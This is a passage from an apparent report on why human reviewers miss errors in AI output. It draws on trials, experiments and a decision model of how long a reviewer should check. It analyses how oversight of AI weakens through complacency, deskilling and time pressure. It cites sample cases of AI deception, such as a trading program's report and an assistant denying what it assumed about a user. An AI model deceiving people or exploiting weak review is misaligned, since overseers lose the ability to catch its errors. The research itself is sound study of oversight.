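The main assumption was that AI can spot a wage a caseworker miscopied from a pay slip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The simulated AI flagged 80% of the kind of errors it could spot, and 80% of its flags were right. Checking a flag took reviewers five minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, took ten minutes and succeeded half the time.

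Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia started at or above the 6% limit. The table shows how many of these 27 each approach brought below the limit.

| Assumption | AI flags only | Flags plus ordinary review | Risk ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 | 25 |
| AI can see fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can also see unreported information | 27 | 27 | 25 |
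| AI flags 60% of the errors it can see | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags all the errors it can see | 21 | 27 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 | 25 |

A perfect detector of visible errors would have added only two jurisdictions to the 19, because the remaining errors left no trace in the file. In Massachusetts, the reviewers ran out of useful flags while the state was still above the limit. The simulation is most open to challenge on which causes of error an AI could detect. Chohlas-Wood chose these causes, and changing the choice moved the result for AI flags alone from 14 to 27.

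The results support using AI together with ordinary review. In the typical jurisdiction where both approaches worked, reviewing by risk alone cost about seven times as much as the combination. The AI's flags lowered the cost of review, and ordinary review of unflagged cases found some of what the AI could not.

Flags can also narrow a review. In the main combination, reviewers checked only the flags in a flagged case. When they also searched the rest of the case, all 27 jurisdictions got below the limit, though usually at a higher cost. The simulated reviewers searched unflagged cases as well as they would have without AI. If the absence of a flag reassures real reviewers, ordinary review will catch less than the table suggests.

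### Reviewers who see only the hard cases

In the claims office, one claim in 100 needs attention, but among the claims that staff see after triage, almost one in four does. Escalation makes the claims staff see even less representative, because the AI handles the easy ones itself and sends staff the doubtful ones.

People learn to spot unusual cases by seeing many ordinary ones. A claims handler can tell that £4,000 is too much for a stained ceiling after handling a few hundred such claims. Someone who joins the office after AI has taken over the routine claims may never develop that knowledge, and the older staff may slowly lose theirs, as Bainbridge's operators lost their feel for the plant. This is an inference, and researchers do not yet seem to have tested it on people who review only what AI sends them.

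The mix of cases may influence a reader's judgment. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues planned for this in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. They explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they deliberately let readers see the AI's risk score, expecting fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. The high-risk group contained one cancer in every 14 examinations, against about one in 1,000 in the rest. Seeing a low score could presumably also make a reader too relaxed about an examination that does show a cancer.

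### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that an organisation can use AI triage to remove human checks without letting more errors through. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or higher. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the others.

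*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all participants. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These results cover interval cancers, cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

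| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The catch rate is the share of all screening-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group.

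The fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82 could be due to chance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. So the trial showed that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, and it may well be better.

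The higher catch rate is statistically significant, but part of the increase comes from in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. AI-supported reading found 68 of these, compared with 45 in the control group. Some would never have harmed the patient, and finding harmless cancers raises the catch rate without helping anyone. However, about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, and screening with AI support also found more invasive cancers, 270 compared with 217.

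### Why the trial could remove readings safely

A radiologist still read every mammogram. In the safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, 36 of the 244 cancers in the AI group came from examinations that only one person read. Screening would have missed all 36 if the software had cleared those examinations without a reader. Six of them were among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. At that rate, a health service that dropped the remaining reading for low scores would miss about one cancer for every 5,000 readings it saved.

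The control group avoided the selective-labels problem because its mammograms never went through the AI. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. If triage had hidden many cancers, screening would have found fewer in the AI group than in the control group, and more would have been found afterwards.

Missed cancers also tend to be found eventually, because they grow until somebody diagnoses them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. For the newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. A hospital that counted only cancers found at screening would see an improvement, but would not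 see that the newer version was no better on interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, so no reader could be expected to catch all of them. An overpaid insurance claim, by contrast, does not become more noticeable with time, so the claims office would have to look for it.

The researchers had also decided in advance that they could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as three cancers per 1,000 women. The normal rate for screening in the region was about five, and the AI group's rate was 6.1. During the trial, the researchers watched the share of women called back for further tests, since a drop could be an early sign that readers were missing cancers.

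Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. They first looked at each examination without the software's marks, although they did see its risk score. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they kept seeing ordinary, unsorted examinations throughout the trial. This probably helped their sense of what is normal, but it also means MASAI cannot show what happens to radiologists who read only sorted examinations.

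*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone detected 0.98 times as many, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04. Because the trial compared the different readers on the same women, a radiologist could still find a cancer that the AI missed.

It is less certain how well these results apply elsewhere. All the MASAI readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. When NHS sites tried Google's mammography AI on live cases, the images differed enough from earlier data that the threshold had to change, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over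 time. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening. A region that adopts it for every woman no longer has a double-read group for comparison, and problems can take two years to show up as interval cancers.

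## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

A reviewer can have the whole file, enough time and full authority to change the answer, and still approve an AI's mistake. One reason is that people check less carefully when a machine is usually right, and this can start on the first day. Another is that people who no longer do the work themselves may slowly lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake.

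An office can get some idea of why its reviewers miss errors by taking the AI away for a few days. Reviewers whose attention had drifted should soon find errors at their old rate, while those who have lost the skill will struggle even when they try hard.

### Checking less when the AI is usually right

Automation complacency appears even in very simple tasks. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which participants searched images for target letters, using boxes that stood in for a machine-learning model's output. When more of the boxes were correct, participants worked faster and got more answers right overall. But they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, even though they could see the mistake just by looking at the letter inside. When the boxes were often wrong, the participants who noticed this searched the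 images thoroughly and were better at finding targets that had no box.

Even diligent reviewers can become complacent when errors are rare. Suppose a claims handler needs ten minutes to check an AI letter against the file, and one letter in 200 is wrong. Finding each error takes about 33 hours of checking on average. If one letter in 20 were wrong, it would take a little over three hours. A handler who checks carefully for a week and finds nothing has learned from experience that the checking made no difference.

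People also replace a full check with a quicker one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who supervised AI coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually work, so people keep using them.

Users may not notice when a reliable AI gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which only six of 48 physicians said afterwards that they had noticed a diagnostic AI becoming less reliable.

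### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs without any AI. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a search task somewhat like airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up each search sooner.

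In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among other everyday objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

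The researchers had warned participants that tools would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically, but this did not prevent the effect. The effect largely disappeared when participants could correct their answers. Many had apparently seen the tool just after pressing the wrong key.

These people spent less than three seconds on each display, so their slips may be more like those of someone clicking through a queue of approvals than those of someone reading a claims file. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a study that found no significant effect of prevalence on their accuracy. But *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) did find an effect among expert mammographers, who missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work and only 12% of the same cancers when half of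 the cases were positive. So expertise and slower work offer at most partial protection against missing rare errors.

The effect matters for AI because a better AI makes errors rarer. In the formula for escaped errors, when q (the share of cases with an error) falls, d (the reviewer's catch rate) can fall too. The lower catch rate doesn't usually cancel the benefit of having fewer errors. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, a searcher would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images that contained 500. If the same number of images contained only ten targets, the searcher would miss three, even though the miss rate would be about four times as high.

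An office that keeps relying on a catch rate from before it adopted AI can underestimate how many errors escape review. Suppose the claims office's reviewer used to catch 80% of 200 errors a month, so 40 escaped. AI then reduces the errors reaching the reviewer to 40 a month. At the old catch rate, eight would escape. If the rate has fallen to 60%, 16 escape, which is fewer than before AI but twice what the office expects.

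A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rare items may also have been less familiar, which would make them harder to recognise. Either way, a reviewer who corrects misspelt names every day may still be poor at spotting a leak that began before the policy did.

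Telling people to slow down may not help much. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was showing participants bursts of images with frequent targets, then telling them whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

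### An experiment with 416 raters

Judging text is very different from searching for letters and tools. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied people who had help from recent language models on harder questions. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task, and whether statements about a culture were true. The researchers recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgments.

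The raters worked in one of three ways:

- **Alone**, with only the question.
- **With candidate answers** from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which offered up to three answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, and raters did not see how confident the model was in each.
- **With subtasks** from Gemini 3 Flash, which split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

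Three people judged each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. Raters were right on 62.5% of questions without AI help, 61.7% with candidate answers, and 64.5% with subtasks. Judging by these averages, the AI help seems to have made almost no difference.

The effect of AI help on the raters' accuracy depended on whether the model got the question right on its own. On questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidate answers. On questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks.

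Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of questions correctly, so the two changes almost cancel out. The table below converts the percentages into correct answers per 1,000 questions.

| Raters' correct answers | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| Change | +48 | −56 | −8 |

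The 48 extra correct answers are of little use to an organisation that uses people to check the AI, because the AI already had those questions right. The 56 lost answers are AI errors that a person working alone could have corrected. An office that tested its reviewers only on overall accuracy would record a drop of less than one percentage point, but it would lose over 40% of the useful corrections.

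Raters also missed more unsafe plans when they had AI assistance. In a set of detailed household-robot tasks, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans when working alone, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They became better at recognising safe plans, as one would expect if they were moving towards the model's answers in general.

### How the help changed the answers

Shi and colleagues had hoped that several candidate answers would help people notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong, but they seldom did. When the model ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the correct one, few of the raters who picked a listed answer chose the correct one: 11% on the deception questions, and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The raters did not know the ranking, so they weren't simply choosing the model's top answer. Perhaps the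 rationale for the wrong answer was more convincing.

The subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to a person, but on the cultural questions Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. The raters mostly reviewed existing answers, like the handler who opens a claim and finds a finished letter.

Two examples suggest that people can follow a wrong answer for different reasons. In one, a trading program bought shares after insider tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three raters working alone agreed. All three who saw Sonnet's candidates called the report deceptive, but they were less confident than those working alone. They seem to have had doubts and followed the model anyway.

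In the other example, an assistant denied knowing a user's gender just after giving an answer that assumed he was male. Three raters working alone spotted the deception in 22 to 50 seconds. Two of the three raters who had Sonnet's candidates missed it. The two usable times in that group were 9 and 28 seconds, so at least one person may not have looked for long. The researchers picked both examples because the help had changed the raters' answers, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

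### What the experiment leaves uncertain

Shi and colleagues say that their comparisons are observational and do not identify the causal effect of AI help. They ran the conditions in separate online studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Within each dataset, the people who had help were different from those who worked alone. If the people with help happened to be less careful, they could have done worse on difficult questions for that reason.

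But less careful people should also do worse on the questions the model got right, and the groups with help did better on those, so a difference between the groups would have to be quite specific to produce the whole pattern. The pattern was also not confined to one large dataset. When the researchers gave all eight datasets equal weight and looked at individual raters, accuracy on questions the model got wrong was 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with subtasks, and neither confidence interval included zero.

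Also, "wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping raters. On the one with factual questions, raters' accuracy fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers, and much of that fall may have come from poor advice.

The absolute numbers also don't transfer to an office. The researchers chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, because they needed questions that both people and models got wrong. A company probably wouldn't keep a claims tool that was wrong a third of the time. The raters weren't experts in the subjects and weren't responsible for the results afterward. A claims reviewer knows more and has more to lose, but also sees far fewer errors, which the search experiments suggest would make each one harder to catch.

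On 12.7% of all questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, far above either alone, but nobody has yet found a dependable way to do this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and answer sources, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better single source.

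### The same wrong mark under two labels

The trial of doctors in Pakistan did not show whether wrong advice misleads people more when it comes from AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, while others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The teachers then gave the mark they thought was right.

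| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they believed it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval runs from a gap 0.63 points narrower to one 0.41 points wider, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

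The table also shows a larger problem that has little to do with AI. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark of 2. On average, the teachers removed only about half of the harsh error and less than half of the lenient one, even though they had a list showing which answers were correct. The first mark apparently influenced them regardless of who had given it, as one would expect from anchoring. Some teachers may have had other reasons for their marks. Several commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or a child's home life into account, and a teacher who wants to encourage a weak student might knowingly give more than 2.

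The teachers deferred to AI even though they generally distrusted it. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups are uncertain. An office therefore can't assume that its most technically confident staff will make the best reviewers.

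Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because strictness made the AI seem competent. They have weaker evidence for this explanation than for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, so they may have been partly justifying that mark. In both scenarios, teachers also rated AI graders as less able than human ones.

People can defer to an AI even when they trust it too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. Yet they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. *Transparent systems, opaque results* similarly concludes from research on diagnostic automation that people depend more on a system as it becomes more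 reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies.

For every 1,000 questions, Shi's raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers corrected only 71 of its 347 errors and gave wrong answers to 107 questions it had got right. So a reviewer who often disagrees with the AI is not necessarily a good check on it, because the disagreements may be over answers the AI got right.

### Colonoscopies without AI

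Attention can recover when people have a reason to look more closely. Loss of skill lasts longer, and it is harder to study because researchers have to observe people working without AI after they have become used to it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked back at colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists had performed without AI at four centres in Poland, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did.

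*Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall in detection without AI. After statistical adjustment, the odds of detection were still about 31% lower than before AI was introduced. According to The Hospitalist, detection without AI fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

The design cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign centres or patients, and they had no comparison group of endoscopists who had never used AI. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, and a change of season or something else at the centres could also have contributed. All the centres were in one country.

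Even if AI was the cause, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They could instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark one, and searched less actively when it was off. That habit of attention might disappear after a few weeks of practice. The study measured how many patients had an adenoma detected, which would fall in either case.

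The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, since it left out the examinations with AI. Budzyń and Romańczyk acknowledge that AI can raise detection and say their finding "does not mean AI should be avoided". The concern is that when the AI is unavailable or misses something, the patient depends on the endoscopist's own search.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A stronger design would follow endoscopists from the start instead of looking back through records. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial that included people with different levels of experience. Experience matters because an AI that marks adenomas might teach a beginner what to look for while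 making an expert less alert.

### An accounting firm that forgot its own work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to automate part of its accountants' work. The accountants' loss of skill became apparent after the firm stopped using the software and they had to do the work themselves.

The researchers describe a loop in which the accountants became complacent as they relied more on the software. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its results less closely. Their skills then weakened, which made them more dependent on the software. Neither the accountants nor their managers necessarily noticed, because the work was still finished on time.

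In this account, inattention and loss of skill reinforce each other. Reviewers who stop examining the results get less practice, which makes the results harder for them to examine. An office that treats every missed error as a lapse of attention may therefore respond too late, by reminding people to look for errors they no longer know how to recognize.

A case study of one firm cannot show how common such a loop is or how quickly it develops. This one also concerned conventional software, which behaves more predictably than a language model. Not every lost skill is a problem; few accountants, for example, need to do long division quickly. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues focus on skills that workers still need because they remain accountable for the result.

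### Juniors who never learn the work

Before AI, a junior handler in the claims office learned by writing letters and having a reviewer send some of them back. The handler might cite the wrong exclusion, or miss a remark in a plumber's report, and then have to find out why the answer was wrong. After several hundred claims, the handler would know that the date a leak started is often in the plumber's report and that it can decide the claim. A reviewer needs the same knowledge to question a summary that leaves the date out.

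A junior who starts with a finished AI letter gets much less of this practice. Most of the letters are correct, so the junior sees few mistakes and makes few of their own. When the junior accepts a wrong letter, they learn from the error only if a reviewer notices it. A few years later the junior becomes a reviewer who can compare a letter with a summary but has little sense of which page of the file to open.

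A claims office may not notice for years that AI has disrupted how it trains reviewers. Suppose it promotes handlers to reviewer after five years of routine claims, and AI takes over those claims this year. For the next few years, the office can still promote people who learned the old way, so its reviews remain about as good as before. The first reviewers who learned only with AI arrive in five years. By then, some of the people who could have taught them will have left, and giving new handlers the old experience will take another five years.

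Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that software organisations can lose the ability to review AI output, and extends the argument to other work that people learn by supervised practice. First, managers see plausible output and conclude that the AI has replaced the skill needed to produce it. Then they hire fewer juniors, and the organisation gradually loses the people who could judge the output. The paper brings together existing research and does not measure how well juniors trained with AI review work, so the second stage is still mostly a prediction.

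The prediction could be wrong. Reviewing AI drafts might teach juniors quickly if someone told them which drafts were wrong and why, and a junior can ask a language model to explain a policy clause at any time. But both have to be done deliberately, whereas the old routine taught people without anyone planning it. Experienced staff can also be in a junior's position. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts over-rely on AI when working slightly outside their own field, and give the example of an experienced developer who uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

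## How approval becomes a formality

An alert, expert reviewer can still sign a wrong letter, because reading the file takes time that the reviewer may not have or may gain nothing by spending.

### More letters than the reviewers can read

A real review is possible only if the reviewers have enough hours for it. Naito writes this as a condition:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, so an office that wants to use it has to measure its own L.

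Suppose a proper review at the claims office takes eight minutes per letter, and the ten reviewers have 80,000 minutes a month between them, enough for 10,000 letters. AI drafting then lets the handlers finish twice as many claims, so the insurer takes over a competitor's household policies without hiring more reviewers. Properly reviewing 20,000 letters a month would take 160,000 minutes, twice the time the reviewers have.

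Reviewers who don't have time to check every letter properly can review half of them properly and leave the rest, or spend four minutes on each. If the office's records must show a review of every letter, they will do the latter. The check becomes weaker even though nobody decided to weaken it and the reviewers may be working as hard as before.

Better AI doesn't necessarily end the shortage. It may shorten a review, for example by linking each statement in a letter to a page in the file, but part of L is the work that follows a judgment, such as explaining a refusal to the customer. Naito argues that this part does not shrink as the AI becomes more accurate. Hiring helps for a while, but by Naito's calculation, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year.

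That calculation is meant for places where anyone can submit work, such as courts and patent offices. A claims office is less exposed because AI does not increase the number of losses, such as burst pipes, but its customers can use AI to write longer claims and more appeals.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US patent office gives examiners less time for each application every time it promotes them. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, according to Frakes and Wasserman, two law professors who study the office. Wasserman told the US Senate that each promotion cuts the allotted hours by roughly 10% to 15%. Examiners in the top grade get about half as much time as those in the bottom grade.

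*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since the study compared examiners with themselves when they had less experience.

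Whether time pressure leads to more approvals or fewer depends on what happens by default when time runs out. Patent examiners have to presume that an application meets the requirements until they find a reason to refuse it, so they grant the patent if they run out of time to search. A claims reviewer checking an AI-drafted letter is in a similar position, because they can approve it with one click but need a reason to change it.

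But a promotion brings higher pay and perhaps less supervision, as well as the change in hours. Experienced examiners might grant more patents because they recognise good applications faster, but then the extra patents should not have been worse than average. The patent office also has a financial reason to grant patents. Wasserman testified that examination fees cover less than half of its examination costs, and that it relies heavily on fees it collects only when it grants a patent. That pressure exists before and after a promotion, so it doesn't easily explain why the same examiner grants more patents afterwards.

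### How long a reviewer should check

Even with unlimited hours, a sensible reviewer would stop checking at some point. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models when a reviewer would stop in order to minimize total time, including the time someone later spends on missed errors.

An AI draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the reviewer needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within t minutes is the catch rate, d:

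d = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

This curve comes from Koopman's 1946 work on search for the US Navy. It rises quickly and then flattens. With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and another 23% in the next five.

At the same κ, a reviewer in the claims office finds 80% of errors in eight minutes and 55% in four. If 2% of the 20,000 letters contain an error, reviewers now miss about 180 of the 400 errors, compared with 40 before the office took on the extra work. Reviewing only half of the letters, for the full eight minutes each, would have been worse, missing 240 errors, because reviewers find the most errors in the early minutes of a check. Reviewing half could be better if the reviewer spent the first three minutes opening the file and finding the right policy.

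An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes later. The expected time for each letter is therefore

t + q × [d × R + (1 − d) × c]

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute later. The expected saving from it is (q(c − R)/κ) × e^(−t/κ), which shrinks as t grows. Setting the saving equal to one minute gives the best checking time:

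t* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the AI's error rate is below q†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best time is zero.

Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. Then q† is 5/590, or 0.85%. The table applies these values to different error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 10,000 drafts |
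|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 50 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the AI becomes ten times as accurate, yet just as many errors escape. The reviewer stops once the chance that a draft contains an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%, because after that another minute of checking isn't worth it. Reaching that point takes 12 minutes with a poor AI and 50 seconds with a good one. The escape rate is q × e^(−t*/κ), and substituting the best time gives q × q†/q = q†. Improving the AI therefore only saves time, until it is so good that checking stops altogether.

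The catch rate falls from 92% to 15% even though this reviewer is never bored or careless, so a falling catch rate does not prove that reviewers have become complacent.

The exact plateau depends on simplifying assumptions: a draft has at most one error that matters, the reviewer raises no false alarms, and there is always somewhere else to look. Lijo also tried a version in which the reviewer stops at the first error found. The escape rate was 0.60% when 30% of drafts were wrong and 0.84% when 2% were, so slightly more errors escaped with the better AI. The escape rate also drifts with other detection curves. The more robust conclusion is that an office can't count on a better AI to reduce escaped errors if reviewers adjust their checking to the AI's error rate.

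### Trusting the AI ten times too much

The reviewer also needs to know the error rate to choose the best checking time. Suppose 10% of the letters are wrong, but the reviewer believes only 1% are. The reviewer then checks each letter for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and 8.5% of the letters go out with an error instead of 0.85%.

The mistaken belief saves about 12 minutes of recorded time per letter, including repairs. After counting the ten hours lost to each escaped error, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per letter, or about 5,600 hours for 10,000 letters. In general, overrating the AI by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per letter, provided the reviewer still checks a little.

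Underestimating the AI does much less harm than overestimating it. If a reviewer believes the AI is ten times worse than it is, they waste about seven minutes per letter. An office that doesn't know how good its AI is should therefore lean towards checking too much.

A manager who measures only speed would wrongly conclude that the reviewer with the mistaken belief is doing better, because that reviewer finishes far sooner. The short checks also find fewer errors, which seems to confirm that the AI is reliable.

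### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and collected no data on people. The model reviewed short briefs written by another AI, each with nine figures from companies' financial filings. Some briefs contained one planted error. The model could look up any figure, and its instructions set a lookup at three minutes and a missed error at ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

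When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, as the model predicted. But the increase was abrupt, and in 96% of reviews it checked either every figure or none. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every figure in every review.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it checked something in every review and let no errors through. Based on the times given in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes afterwards.

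Lijo also tried warning the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

Whenever an error got through, the model had reviewed the work without looking at a figure that exposed it. In all 20 cases where the model looked at such a figure, it corrected the error. People may not do as well, since the Greek teachers who marked exercises left much of a wrong mark uncorrected even when they had a list of the correct answers.

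The experiment supports the claim that overrating an AI makes a reviewer faster and worse. It doesn't confirm the plateau, because nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so there were no missed errors to compare. It also tested only one model, which followed the costs given in its instructions. An employee has to guess those costs and may care more about some than others.

### Cigna's batch denials

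Cigna is one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporting drew on internal records and interviews with former employees.

The system, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna will pay. According to the former employees, doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one, who added that 50 claims took ten seconds.

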